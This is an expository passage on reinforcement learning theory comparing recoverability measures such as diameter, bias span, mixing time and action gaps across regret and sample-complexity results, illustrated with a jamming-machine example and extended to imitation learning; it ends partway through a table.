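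Neither the diameter nor the uniform mixing time bounds the other, as Wang and colleagues show with two small environments. In the first, the agent's only action moves it around a ring of states. The diameter is about the number of states, but the agent's position always depends on where it started, so the policy never mixes. Adding a small chance of staying put makes the mixing time finite, but that time can still be arbitrarily long while the diameter hardly changes. The second environment has two states. The agent leaves state x with probability 1/D and always returns on the next step. With D = 1,000, the mixing time is 1, because the agent is almost certainly in x after one step from either state. The diameter is 1,000, the average wait before the agent leaves x. Here the mixing time is the better measure of recovery, because recovery takes only one step.

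Ortner remarks that for reversible chains, whose behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards in time, the mixing time is at most proportional to the longest expected travel time under the policy. The bound needs an extra condition, for example that the agent stays put at least half the time. Without one, it can fail even for two-state chains, which are reversible whenever they can move both ways. With p = 0.99, the reckless policy takes 70 steps to mix, although no journey takes more than 1.01 steps on average.

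### Algorithms that rely on mixing

Ortner's algorithm, OSP, treats each policy as a separate option. From the record of past steps, it pieces together a sample path for every policy, using each observation at most once per path. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to the average reward on the path, and follows the policy with the highest total. The allowance grows with √t_mix, because a slowly mixing policy needs a longer path for a reliable estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

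4·log(8T²/δ)·√(t_mix·SAT),

provided that T is large enough. Since different policies can use the same observations, the bound does not grow with the number of policies.

For the machine with δ = 0.05, "large enough" means about 6.4 quadrillion steps. OSP also has to examine all A^S policies, and Knight Quest, the 360-state game on which Fruit and colleagues tested SCAL, has more than 10^325 of them. Finally, OSP needs an upper bound on the mixing time. Ortner suggests guessing log T, but log T exceeds the true value only after about e^t_mix steps, which is 1.2 million for a mixing time of 14 and more than 10^43 for a mixing time of 100.

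Wei and colleagues' MDP-OOMD is a model-free algorithm, which means it estimates the value of actions directly instead of first estimating transition probabilities. It runs a separate learning rule in each state and keeps its policy fixed for blocks of 16·t_mix·t_hit·(log₂T)² steps, long enough to collect data from every state. Its expected regret is of order √(t_mix³·m·A·T), ignoring logarithms, where m is the mismatch coefficient. The user has to supply t_mix and t_hit.

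Wei and colleagues use a stricter cutoff of 1/4 for the mixing time, which gives 18 steps for the first worn machine. In a run of a billion steps, each block then lasts about 2.8 million steps. For the safer machine, each block lasts about 286 million steps because the algorithm has to wait for jams to occur before it can learn how to handle them. Their other algorithm, Optimistic Q-learning, needs only a weakly communicating environment and an upper bound on the bias span, but its regret grows with T^(2/3).

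Mixing times also dominated early work with a generative model, or simulator. According to Tuynman and colleagues, Jin and Sidford proved that some environments require on the order of SA·t_mix/ε² samples to find a policy within ε of the optimal gain. Later work matched this bound with algorithms that take the mixing time as input. A 2024 algorithm by Jin and colleagues did not need that input, but its bound was of order SA·t_mix⁸/ε⁸. For the machine with ε = 0.01, the first expression is 560,000 and the second is about 6 × 10^25. The plug-in method of Zurek and Chen estimates a model and solves it, with two small adjustments. It achieves the first bound, up to constants and logarithms, without needing the mixing time.

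### Why recent work uses the span

Wang and colleagues asked why the difficulty of learning the best policy should depend on the worst one. The dependence came from the method of earlier proofs, which replaced the average-reward problem with a discounted one. Because the learner might return any policy, these proofs bounded the resulting error for every policy, which required every policy to mix. Wang and colleagues instead bounded the error by the span of a policy's discounted values. They needed to control this span only for the optimal policies of the two problems, because a nearly optimal policy has nearly the same values and hence nearly the same span.

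Span-based results now cover environments where some policies never mix, and their bounds are often smaller than those based on mixing time. For example, *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) replaces a bound that grows with (t_mix/ε)⁵ with one that grows with (sp(h\*)/ε)³ for estimating the optimal gain. The learner in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) achieves the best span-based rate without needing the span as an input, which removes one of the remaining advantages of mixing-time methods.

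Recoverability calls for the same change of focus, because recovery depends on the best policy available after the mistake, whereas mixing time describes how fast a fixed policy makes the starting state irrelevant. Using only the optimal policy's mixing time, as Ortner would have liked to do in the regret bound, would remove the influence of bad policies. For the machine, this mixing time would be about 1.4/p steps for small p, so it would even track the loss from a jam. But it would still ignore how much reward the agent loses on each step. It would also be infinite whenever the optimal policy has to alternate between two states, even if starting in the worse one loses only half a unit of reward.

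## Estimating these quantities in an unknown environment

Every calculation so far has used known transition probabilities. In most environments of interest these are unknown, so anyone assessing recoverability has to work from data. They can estimate the diameter, estimate the bias span, or use a learner that performs well without either number.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. With a generative model, the learner can sample repair attempts from Jammed as often as it likes without jamming the machine. A simulator that lets the user save and restore its state serves the same purpose. In a single run without resets, the learner sees only the states it reaches, so it has to jam the machine to learn anything about repair. A physical robot usually provides only data from such runs.

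| Approach | With a generative model | In a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the diameter | Within a factor of 4, from about D²S²A samples | Within a factor of 4, from about D³SA steps |
| Estimate the bias span | No limit on the samples needed | No limit on the steps needed |
| Use a learner that needs neither | Gain within ε of optimal, from about SAH/ε² samples | Regret of order √(HSAT), once T is large enough |

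Here H is the bias span, or 1 if the span is smaller. The entries leave out constants and logarithms.

### Why the span is so hard to estimate

Tuynman and colleagues proved the entries for the bias span with an example that has only three states:

- In state 1, the agent can stay and earn 0.5 per step, or move to state 3 for a reward of 0.
- In state 2, it can stay and earn R per step, or move to state 1 for a reward of 0.
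- In state 3, it can move to state 1, or try to reach state 2, which succeeds with probability p per attempt. Either way the reward is 0.

If R is below 0.5, state 1 is the best place to be. An agent anywhere else can get there in one step and loses 0.5 on the way, so the bias span is 0.5. If R is above 0.5, state 2 is the best place. An agent in state 1 needs one step to reach state 3 and then an average of 1/p attempts to reach state 2, and it loses R on each step. The span is therefore R(1 + p)/p.

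With p = 0.01, the span is 0.5 when R = 0.499 and 50.6 when R = 0.501. The span jumps by 50 as R passes 0.5, however close together the two values of R are, and a smaller p makes the jump larger.

To estimate the span, the learner must find out whether R is above or below 0.5. If the reward in state 2 is randomly 0 or 1 with average R, telling 0.499 from 0.501 takes about a million samples, and telling 0.4999 from 0.5001 takes about a hundred million. Yet as long as R is below 0.5, the environment has three states, two actions and a span of 0.5, so no formula in S, A and the span can bound the number of samples needed.

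The theorem covers any algorithm that must return a value between the true span and the true span plus some tolerance, with a failure probability below about 0.9 percent. For every tolerance and every number of samples, there is an environment of this kind where the algorithm needs more than that number on average, even with a generative model. The same is true when the tolerance is a percentage of the true span instead of a fixed amount. The full proof adds a few transitions that make the environment ergodic, so the problem does not come from unusual connections between states.

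The jump matters less than its size suggests. When R = 0.501, an agent that leaves state 1 gives up 50.6 units of reward to gain 0.001 per step, so it takes about 50,600 steps to recover the loss. Over 1,000 steps, the agent would do better to stay. The largest 1,000-step loss between any two states is 0.5 when R = 0.499 and 1.5 when R = 0.501, and this difference disappears as the two values of R approach each other.

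The T-step loss never jumps in this way. If each estimated mean reward is off by at most e, and each estimated next-state distribution misplaces at most σ of its probability, then the estimated T-step loss between two states is off by at most 2eT + σT². This bound is loose for large T, but the bias span has no such bound.

The optimal gain is also easy to pin down here. Tuynman and colleagues use a check that works with any guess b at the biases. For each state, compute

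max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) b(s') ] − b(s).

The optimal gain lies between the lowest and the highest of these numbers, and so does the gain of the policy that picks the maximising actions. For the machine, a wrong guess of −8 for Jammed and 0 for Working gives 0.8 and 1, and the correct guess of −10 for Jammed gives 1 in both states. In the three-state example, with b = 0 for states 1 and 2 and −0.5 for state 3, a learner that knows only that R is between 0.499 and 0.501 can conclude that the optimal gain is in the same range. The learner then has a nearly optimal policy, even though it cannot tell whether the span is 0.5 or 50.

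### Estimating the diameter

In the three-state example, the diameter is 101 whatever R is. Rewards do not affect travel times, so a near-tie between two policies does no harm. Tuynman and colleagues adapt an estimator by Tarbouriech and others that needs a generative model:

1. Guess that the diameter is at most W, starting with W = 1.
2. Sample every action in every state until the confidence sets for the transition probabilities have a width of 1/(4W) or less.
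3. For each destination, compute the shortest travel times in the most favourable plausible model.
4. If the longest of these times exceeds W, double W and go back to the second step. Otherwise stop, and scale the result up to allow for the optimism.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between D and 4D. Making the confidence sets ten times narrower guarantees an estimate at most 16 percent too high, but takes about a hundred times as many samples.

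For the machine, with D = 10 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound is about 900,000 samples. If repair succeeds with probability 0.001, the bound is 14 billion. If repair never succeeds, the procedure never ends, because the most favourable plausible model always includes some chance of repair and the guess keeps doubling. The estimator therefore cannot establish that a diameter is infinite, although it can confirm a finite one.

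Much of this effort comes from not knowing which journeys matter. Someone who already knows how to repair the machine can time 100 repairs, which take about 1,000 steps in total, and the average will typically be within 10 percent of the true mean.

The span is never larger than the diameter, so a learner can use the estimated diameter wherever an algorithm requires an upper bound on the span. Tuynman and colleagues used this substitution to obtain the first method that finds a nearly optimal policy with no prior knowledge. The method takes on the order of SAD/ε² + S²AD² samples. The substitution is wasteful when the diameter is much larger than the span, as in the three-state example with R below 0.5, where the diameter is about 200 times the span.

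### Accidents that have not happened yet

In a single run, the learner has to travel to each state it wants to sample, which can take up to D steps each time. The method for this setting needs on the order of SAD²/ε² + S²AD³ steps.

Tuynman and colleagues proved that a learner in a single run cannot get by with a number of steps that depends on the span instead, even if it is told the span. Their proof uses the ladder from the section on the diameter. The ladder's bias span is at most S because the climb is short for an agent that knows the way. In the earlier example, however, the first fall comes only after millions of steps, and until then the learner has no information about the way up. It needs that information because an agent that climbs at random spends about 18 percent of its time on the ladder in the long run, far more than the required accuracy of 0.01 allows.

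High early rewards are not evidence that a policy is good. In another of their examples, an environment moves between two states regardless of what the agent does. One policy earns 1 per step in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other policy does the reverse. If the environment leaves the first state with probability 0.001 per step and returns with probability 0.0005, the first policy has a gain of 1/3 and the second has a gain of 2/3. But an agent that starts in the first state earns more with the worse policy for at least the first 1,000 steps.

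### Choosing a horizon without knowing the span

With a generative model, a learner can match the best span-based rate without estimating the span. The standard method estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state, and then solves the estimated model with a discount factor γ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the resulting policy's gain falls short of the optimum by at most

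(1 − γ)·sp(h\*) + √((sp(h\*) + 1)/n) + 1/((1 − γ)n).

The first term is the error from discounting, which shrinks as the horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows. The last term is the error from limited data, which grows with the horizon. The best compromise is a horizon of about √(n(sp(h\*) + 1)), or 332 steps for the machine with n = 10,000, but computing it requires knowing the span.

In 2025, Zurek and Chen found a way around this. Their method tries horizons between √n and n, each double the last. For n = 10,000, these are the seven values from 128 to 8,192. For each horizon, it computes a policy and a lower bound on that policy's gain that holds with high probability, then returns the policy with the highest bound. A policy's gain equals (1 − γ) times its discounted value, averaged over the states it visits in the long run, so the gain is at least (1 − γ) times the lowest discounted value, which the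 learner can estimate. A second version also computes an upper bound on the optimal gain and collects data until the two bounds are within ε of each other.

The limits come with the policy, so the user also learns how good the policy is. With the published constants, though, the lower limit for the machine rises above zero only after about 240 million samples of each action in each state. Zurek and Chen did not try to make the constants small.

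They also warn that the horizon their method picks is not an implicit estimate of the span and cannot be used as one. The method picks a horizon to balance two errors, and the best choice may be far from the horizon the span would suggest.

Another algorithm in the same paper penalises policies with a large span. Its guarantee compares the learner with the policy that has the best trade-off between gain and span, as long as that policy has the same gain from every state. In the three-state example with R = 0.501, staying in state 1 has a gain of 0.5 and a span of 0.5, while the optimal policy has a gain of 0.501 and a span of 50.6. With little data, the guarantee compares the learner with the policy of staying in state 1, which is much easier to learn and has a gain only 0.001 lower.

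### Learning in a single run without the span

In 2024 Victor Boone and Zihan Zhang matched EBF's regret rate of √(HSAT) with PMEVI-DT, which runs efficiently and needs no bound on the span. As Zamir and colleagues describe it, at the start of each episode the algorithm uses the data to build a confidence set for the optimal bias h\*. It then runs a version of UCRL2's extended value iteration and forces the values into that set, which rules out many overly optimistic models. It also uses the set to tighten the confidence limits on the transition probabilities. The set must contain h\*, but the algorithm does not need a value for the span.

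The difficulty is how long the guarantee takes to become useful. Up to logarithms, the regret bound of PMEVI-DT is

√(HSAT) + H·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20).

The second term grows only slightly more slowly than the first. The ratio of √T to T^(9/20) is T^(1/20), which takes about a million steps to reach 2. The first term therefore dominates only once T exceeds H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰, which is called the burn-in cost.

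Zamir and colleagues greatly reduced it in March 2026 with a simpler algorithm called FOCUS. It estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and computes discounted values with a horizon of T steps. Like SCAL, it lowers any value that is too far above the lowest one. Earlier algorithms of this type updated their values once per step, so the values lagged behind the data when the horizon was long. FOCUS repeats the update until the values settle.

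A user who knows the span sets the cap to twice its value. Otherwise, FOCUS uses a cap of √(T/(S³A)), which eventually exceeds twice the span in any weakly communicating environment but is larger than necessary in a long run.

The table shows the results of applying the published formulas to the machine and to the game Knight Quest. Because the formulas omit constants and logarithms, only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

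| Algorithm | Needs the span | Burn-in cost | Machine | Knight Quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBF | Yes | H⁶S⁴A⁴ + H⁶S⁶A² + H³S¹²A³ | 550 million | 10³⁵ |
| PMEVI-DT | No | H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ | 10²⁸ | 10¹²⁵ |
| FOCUS, given the span | Yes | HS³A | 160 | 1.2 billion |
| FOCUS, not given the span | No | H²S³A | 1,600 | 4 billion |

UCRL2, REGAL and SCAL are missing because their bounds never reach the √(HSAT) rate, however long the run.

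### The price of not knowing the span

FOCUS needs a longer burn-in when it does not know the span, with H² in place of H. Zamir and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this increase. They compare two environments that an agent cannot tell apart without a long search.

In both worlds the agent starts in state 1, where it can stay and earn 0.5 per step, or try to leave and earn 0. An attempt succeeds with probability 1/B and takes the agent to state 2, where each step earns 1. The agent can remain in state 2 forever in the first world, but returns to state 1 after one step in the second. The optimal gain is 1 and the bias span is B in the first world, and both are 0.5 in the second.

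An agent that never looks for state 2 loses 0.5 per step in the first world, so an algorithm with a useful guarantee there must search for it, which takes about B attempts. The two worlds differ only in what happens in state 2, so the algorithm searches just as long in the second world, where each attempt loses 0.5 units.

Suppose T is a million and B is 10,000. In the first world, staying at home would lose 500,000 units, so a search that loses about 10,000 is well worth making. In the second world, the same search loses about 5,000 units and finds nothing of value. An algorithm given the span of 0.5 could skip the search, and the optimal rate √(HSAT) is only about 2,000 even with H set to 1.

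The proof makes B grow in proportion to √T. If the extra term in an algorithm's regret bound grew more slowly than H², the algorithm would still have to search in the first world to meet the bound. But that search would add more regret in the second world than the bound allows, so no algorithm can meet the bound in both.

A generative model removes this overhead, up to logarithmic factors, because the learner can sample state 2 without first reaching it. In a single run, a user with good reason to believe an upper bound on the span should supply it, but a bound that is too low can be worse than none, as the SCAL example showed.

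### How many samples are enough

In November 2026, Zurek and Chen settled how many samples a learner with a generative model needs, up to a constant factor. If H is an upper limit on the span and at least 1, the answer is

SA·H·log(SA/δ)/ε²,

and if the learner has only an upper limit D on the diameter, it is

SA·D·log(SA/δ)/ε².

Earlier bounds contained additional logarithms of H, D or 1/ε. Both new results come from solving a model estimated from the samples. The span-based version discounts rewards, with a horizon that depends on H. The diameter-based version solves the average-reward problem directly, so it does not require prior knowledge of D.

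The matching lower bounds apply to learners that decide in advance how often to sample each action. An earlier lower bound by Wang and colleagues also covers learners that decide as they go, but it has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). Learners that decide as they go could therefore gain at most a logarithmic factor if they return a deterministic policy.

For an environment of the machine's size with δ = 0.05, the diameter-based theorem requires about 26 million samples of each action in each state to guarantee a gain within 0.1 of the optimum. The span-based theorem has a much larger constant, so it gives the better guarantee only if the diameter is more than about 160 times H.

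### Exits too rare to appear in the data

In an estimated model, any transition that never occurred in the data has probability zero. Suppose a repair succeeds with probability 0.001 and the learner has sampled 1,000 attempts. There is a 37 percent chance that all of them failed. If they did, the estimated machine is irreparable, with an infinite diameter, a bias span of 0 and a gain gap of 1 for the reckless action. The real machine has a diameter of 1,000, a bias span of 1,000 and a gain gap of 0.

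After 1,000 failures in a row, a learner can conclude with 95 percent confidence that a repair takes more than about 330 attempts on average. It cannot tell from these data whether the average is a thousand, a billion or infinite, so it cannot distinguish a trap from a quasi-trap whose exit is rare enough. A learner that treats its estimated model as correct assumes the jam is permanent, while an optimistic learner such as UCRL2 assumes the highest chance of repair that the data allow.

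Zurek and Chen cite an earlier example showing that the span cannot generally replace the diameter in guarantees for the method that solves the estimated model directly when n is much smaller than D. More data help only if we can collect on the order of 1/p samples. Otherwise, the answer has to come from knowledge of how the machine works, such as the graph of possible transitions that Yu and Heidt's algorithm requires.

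### When the model is slightly wrong

A simulator may differ slightly from the real environment, no matter how many samples are drawn from it. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) studies an agent that has to do well in the worst environment close to a given model, where up to a share σ of the probability in each next-state distribution may be misplaced. It compares the span of the model with a robust span, which comes from an optimality equation that assumes the worst such error at every step.

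A proof shows that neither span limits the other. For any σ above 0 and any two numbers of at least 1, some environment has the first number as the span of its model and the second as its robust span. Computing a span of 2 from an excellent simulator therefore isn't enough to conclude that the robust span is near 2.

The three-state example shows how this can happen, although it does not meet all the conditions of the theorem. With R = 0.501 and p = 0.01, the model's span is 50.6. With an allowed error of σ = 0.001, an agent in state 2 falls, in the worst case, into state 3 once in 1,000 steps and needs 111 attempts to get back, so its gain drops to 0.451. Staying in state 1 still gives 0.4995, because an agent that slips out of it can return almost at once. The optimal policy therefore changes, and the robust span is only 1.5.

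The gain is much less sensitive to these errors. Yang and colleagues also proved that errors of this size lower the optimal gain by at most σ times the model's span (or σ, if the span is below 1), and that some policy that is optimal for the model keeps the loss within this limit. The machine's loss can equal this limit. With σ = 0.01, careful handling may jam it one time in a hundred and repair may succeed only 9 percent of the time, which reduces the gain from 1 to 0.9. The model's span therefore indicates how sensitive the gain is to errors in the model, although it does not predict the robust span.

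This result assumes that every environment within the margin of error is unichain, so it excludes the most serious case, in which repair is impossible. If σ is 0.1 or more, repair may be impossible. A careful agent then stays in whichever state it starts in, so the machine is not unichain and the theorem does not apply. A model can therefore support the claim that repair is possible only if its error is smaller than the repair probability.

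### What to report

The T-step loss is usually the best figure to report for a recoverability claim, with T set to the period that matters to the user. It covers both traps and quasi-traps, and errors in the data change it only by a limited amount. Reporting it for two or three values of T also shows whether the loss is still growing.

When reporting recovery time, it is best to name the policy used to bring the agent back and give the number of successful and failed attempts and the length of each. Apart from sampling error, the average time under one policy is an upper limit on the average time under the fastest policy. Leaving out failed attempts makes recovery look faster than it is. It is more accurate to record that the agent had not recovered after a given number of steps than to call the failure permanent, which the data don't show.

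Anyone who reports an estimate of the diameter should say whether it comes from a simulator or a single run, and whether there were independent grounds for believing that every state is reachable. If the procedure did not finish, they should give the last value of W that it ruled out, as a lower bound on the diameter.

A bias span computed from data describes the estimated model, so a report of the span should say so and give the scale of the rewards. Recomputing the span after shifting the rewards and transition probabilities within their margins of error helps show how sensitive it is to estimation error. If the span changes from 0.5 to 50, the report should give that range, along with the gains and spans of the competing policies. The range can still be too narrow, because a few trial shifts may miss the point at which the optimal policy changes.

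## Measuring the severity of a single action

The diameter, bias span and mixing time each give one number for a whole environment, so they cannot rank the mistakes an agent might make in it. Suppose the agent can handle a Working machine in six ways.

| Action | Reward now | Effect on the machine | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | None | 0 |
| Sloppy | 0.9 | None | 0.1 |
| Risky | 1 | Jams it one time in a hundred | 0.1 |
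| Idle | 0 | None | 1 |
| Reckless | 1 | Jams it | 10 |
| Kick | 0 | Jams it | 11 |

The diameter and the bias span of this environment are both 10, which tells us nothing about whether idling is worse than kicking. The last column does. The action gap is the total reward lost by taking one action and acting optimally afterwards. If the optimal gain is the same from every state, it is

gap(s,a) = ρ\* + h\*(s) − r(s,a) − Σ p(s'|s,a) h\*(s').

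By the optimality equation, the best action in s makes the sum r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) h\*(s') equal to ρ\* + h\*(s). The gap of another action is the amount by which its sum falls short of ρ\* + h\*(s), so it is never negative. Boone and Maillard (2025) call it the Bellman gap in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*. For the reckless action, the gap is 1 + 0 − 1 − (−10) = 10, or 1 if a Jammed machine gives a reward of 0.9 per step.

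The bias span limits every gap, because an action can cost at most sp(h\*) plus the reward forgone on the step itself, which is at most 1:

gap(s,a) ≤ 1 + sp(h\*).

Kicking the machine reaches this limit.

The action gap averages over outcomes, as the gain gap does, so it does not distinguish the sloppy action from the risky one. Reporting the possible outcomes and their probabilities as well would show the difference. The action gap also misses permanent damage, as the bias span does, so the reckless action has an action gap of 0 if repair is impossible. An evaluation therefore has to use the gain gap first to identify actions that cause permanent loss, and can then use the action gap to rank the rest.

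### A ledger of mistakes

Action gaps add up to regret. If we rearrange the definition, the expected reward at step t is

ρ\* + h\*(s_t) − E[h\*(s_{t+1})] − gap(s_t, a_t).

When we add this up over T steps, each intermediate bias appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and the last remain:

expected regret = E[sum of the gaps of the actions taken] + E[h\*(s_{T+1})] − h\*(s₁).

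*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* uses this identity to show that regret grows only when the agent takes suboptimal actions, apart from the change in bias, which always lies between −sp(h\*) and sp(h\*).

We can read the identity as assigning the full loss from each mistake to the step where the agent makes it. Suppose the agent is reckless on the first step and acts optimally from then on. The loss assigned to the first step is 10, but the agent's regret is still 0 after that step because it has just earned a reward of 1. The difference is accounted for by the machine's change in bias from 0 to −10. After ten repair steps the expected regret is 6.5, and it approaches 10 as the repair becomes more likely to have succeeded.

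An agent that starts with a Jammed machine and repairs it also has an expected regret that approaches 10, but all its gaps are 0. The regret comes entirely from the change in bias, because the agent started in a bad state but made no mistake. Bad luck doesn't create a gap either. In the version with wear, careful handling jams the machine one time in a hundred, but its gap is still 0 because the optimal gain of 0.909 already accounts for these jams.

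The ledger also separates a mistake from a poor recovery. Suppose the agent can choose between the usual repair, which succeeds with probability 0.1, and a clumsy one, which succeeds with probability 0.001. Each clumsy attempt has a gap of

1 − 10 − 0 + 0.999 × 10 = 0.99.

An agent that is reckless once and then keeps using the clumsy method needs 1,000 attempts on average, so it loses 10 units by jamming the machine and 990 by repairing it badly.

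### Moving reward to an earlier step

The bias span depends on when the agent receives its reward, whereas the gap does not. Potential-based reward shaping demonstrates this. The technique, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to every reward:

shaped reward = r − φ(s) + φ(s').

Over a run, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. Dai uses this to prove that shaping leaves every policy's gain unchanged, because those two terms divided by T go to zero as T grows.

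Now let the potential be the optimal bias, φ = h\*. The average shaped reward of an action is then

r(s,a) − h\*(s) + Σ p(s'|s,a) h\*(s') = ρ\* − gap(s,a).

Each action's reward includes its full consequences immediately. Careful handling still gives a reward of 1, but the reckless action gives 1 − 10 = −9. A repair attempt gives 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or 1 on average. An agent can therefore average 1 per step from either state, and the bias span is 0. The best actions are the same as before, and the gap of the reckless action is still 1 − (−9) = 10.

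Shaping with any potential φ leaves the gap unchanged. It changes the optimal bias from h\* to h\* − φ, but the potentials cancel when we put this and the shaped reward into the formula for the gap. Because the bias changes, its span can be 10 or 0 for the same machine with the same mistakes, depending on whether the agent loses its reward during the repair or at the moment of the jam.

This does not make the machine easy to learn. The shaped rewards lie between −9 and 10, while the regret guarantees assume rewards between 0 and 1. The limit of 1 + sp(h\*) on the gap also fails, because it would be 1 and the gap is 10. Adding 9 to the average rewards and dividing by 10 fits them into the usual range and reduces the gap to 1, but each new unit is worth 10 old ones. The designer also has to know h\* to choose this potential, and knowing h\* amounts to having solved the problem.

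Shaping has much less effect on the maximum expected hitting cost, κ, the reward-based version of the diameter. Dai proves that shaping can at most halve or double κ, provided that κ is finite, the optimal gain is below the highest possible reward and the shaped rewards stay within the allowed range. This is because shaping lowers the expected hitting cost in one direction by exactly as much as it raises it in the other, so the round-trip total stays the same. In Dai's example, an agent falls short of the highest reward by 0.11 per step in one state and by 0.1 in the other, and can cross between them with probability 0.05 per step. Shaping reduces κ from 2.2 to 2.1.

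The theorem does not cover the original machine, whose optimal gain equals the highest reward, but the same reasoning applies. Going from Working to Jammed loses no reward and the repair loses 10, so no potential can bring the larger loss below 5. If the shaped rewards must stay between 0 and 1, κ can only fall from 10 to 9, because shaping can lower the reckless action's reward by at most 1.

### Recoverability in imitation learning

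Researchers in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert instead of learning from rewards, derived almost the same quantity in a different way. The simplest method is behavior cloning, which trains the learner to predict the expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that if the learner errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it may lose up to T²ε over T steps. The learner has up to T chances to make a first error, which may lead it to states it has never seen, where it can keep erring until the end.

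The machine illustrates this if we give the agent both methods of repair. An expert who starts with a Working machine never jams it, so the demonstrations contain no repairs. A learner that jams the machine by mistake then cannot know which method to use.

The remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right actions, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. Its training data therefore include the results of its own mistakes. Let ε now be its error rate in the states it reaches itself, and let u be the most that a single deviation can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss is then at most

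uTε.

The proof moves the switch from learner to expert one step earlier each time. Each move changes who chooses a single action, and accounts for at most u of the performance gap if the learner and expert disagree there. The regret identity adds up the effects of single actions in the same way, but compares the learner with the optimal policy instead of the expert.

If the expert repairs the machine properly, u is just under 10. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 1, compared with 100 for T²ε. But the two bounds use error rates from different sets of states, so part of the improvement depends on the learner's ability to imitate the expert after a mistake. If repair is impossible, u is 999 and the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small if the expert can soon return to the kind of states it would have been in anyway, for example when the expert's policy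 mixes rapidly.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this quantity the recoverability parameter, μ. It is the largest loss from replacing one of the expert's actions by any other, over all states and steps. If the expert is optimal, μ is the largest action gap, measured over an episode of H steps. They then show that it matters less than it seems. Leaving out constants, the guarantees after n demonstrated or labelled episodes are

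DAgger: μ·H·log|Π|/n

Behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss: R·log|Π|/n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, one of which is the expert's, and R is the most reward an episode can give. The expert has to be deterministic. With H = R = 1,000 and μ = 10, the guarantee for behavior cloning is ten times better.

This works because the learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and the learner can estimate it from the expert's runs alone. A disagreement reduces an episode's total reward by at most R, whether or not the learner recovers. This is consistent with the T²ε bound, because that bound takes the error rate per step as given, while the logarithmic loss controls the share of whole episodes that contain an error.

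Foster and colleagues also prove that in some environments with μ = 1, no algorithm can avoid a loss of order H/n, even if it can consult the expert during learning. Easy recovery therefore does not always reduce the number of demonstrations required. It does help when the learner must learn a separate rule for each step of the episode, because μ then replaces R in the guarantee. But Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical systems share what they learn across steps.

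μ also matters when the cost of labels is counted per state instead of per episode, as in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024). In the paper's version of DAgger, the expert labels one state in each run. This method has a better guarantee than behavior cloning if an interactive label costs less than about R/μ times as much as a recorded one. With R = 1,000 and μ = 10, an interactive label could cost up to about 100 times as much. In experiments on simulated robot control tasks with 1,000 steps, the method matched or beat behavior cloning on several of the tasks with half as many labels.

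Consulting the expert can also help for reasons unrelated to recovery. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that tries to match an expert whose actions are sometimes replaced by noise, but without the noise. If the learner has only recorded runs, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. When each action has a 10 percent chance of being replaced, only about one in 38,000 demonstrations of 100 steps has no noise. If the learner can query the noisy expert in states it reaches itself, the number it needs grows only polynomially.

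It is therefore hard to tell from experiments how much of DAgger's advantage comes from recoverability. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), loss rose strongly with behavior cloning as episodes grew from 50 to 450 steps, but less with DAgger. The paper gives recoverability as a likely reason for this difference, but suggests that the deeper problem for behavior cloning was that the learner could not represent the expert's policy. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that a DAgger-style method improved language-model agents on software tasks, partly through better recovery from errors. The agents also got better at searching and editing, so their scores do not isolate the effect of recovery.

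A related problem affects a learner that adjusts each action only by how far it differs from the teacher's at that moment. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) gives a two-step problem where this method settles on a policy with a value of 1/3, although one with a value of 2/5 is available. The method fails because an early choice can lead to disagreement later, and it does not trace that disagreement back to the choice. Like the reckless action's immediate reward of 1, the immediate difference between two actions is a poor guide to severity because it leaves out later consequences.

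### Guarantees that weigh each mistake

Both u and μ are maxima, so one terrible action determines them even if no sensible learner would take it. Kosoy's objection to worst-case regret bounds therefore applies to u and μ too.

Gap-dependent bounds go some way towards answering this. Boone and Maillard consider consistent algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every environment of a given class. They prove that in any communicating environment M, the expected regret of such an algorithm is at least

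K(M)·log T, apart from terms that grow more slowly than log T.

Earlier results of this kind mostly required ergodic environments. Later in 2025, Boone gave an algorithm that achieves this rate, with the same constant K(M), in every communicating environment. UCRL2 also has a logarithmic bound, but its main term contains the square of the diameter.

To find K(M), we consider the rival models that agree with M about everything an optimal agent keeps doing, but in which every optimal policy of M is suboptimal. The learner has to try other actions often enough to rule out all of these rivals. K(M) is the smallest total gap, per unit of log T, that the learner can incur in doing so. How much a mistake adds to K(M) therefore depends on both its gap and how many times the learner has to make it.

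Suppose careful and reckless handling each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner knows everything about the machine except the average reward of the reckless action. Let L be the reward lost during an average repair. The reckless action has a gap of L, and would be worthwhile only if its average reward were above 0.5 + L. The table shows the leading term of the unavoidable regret over a billion steps.

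| Gap of the reckless action | Tries needed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 104,000 | 1,036 |
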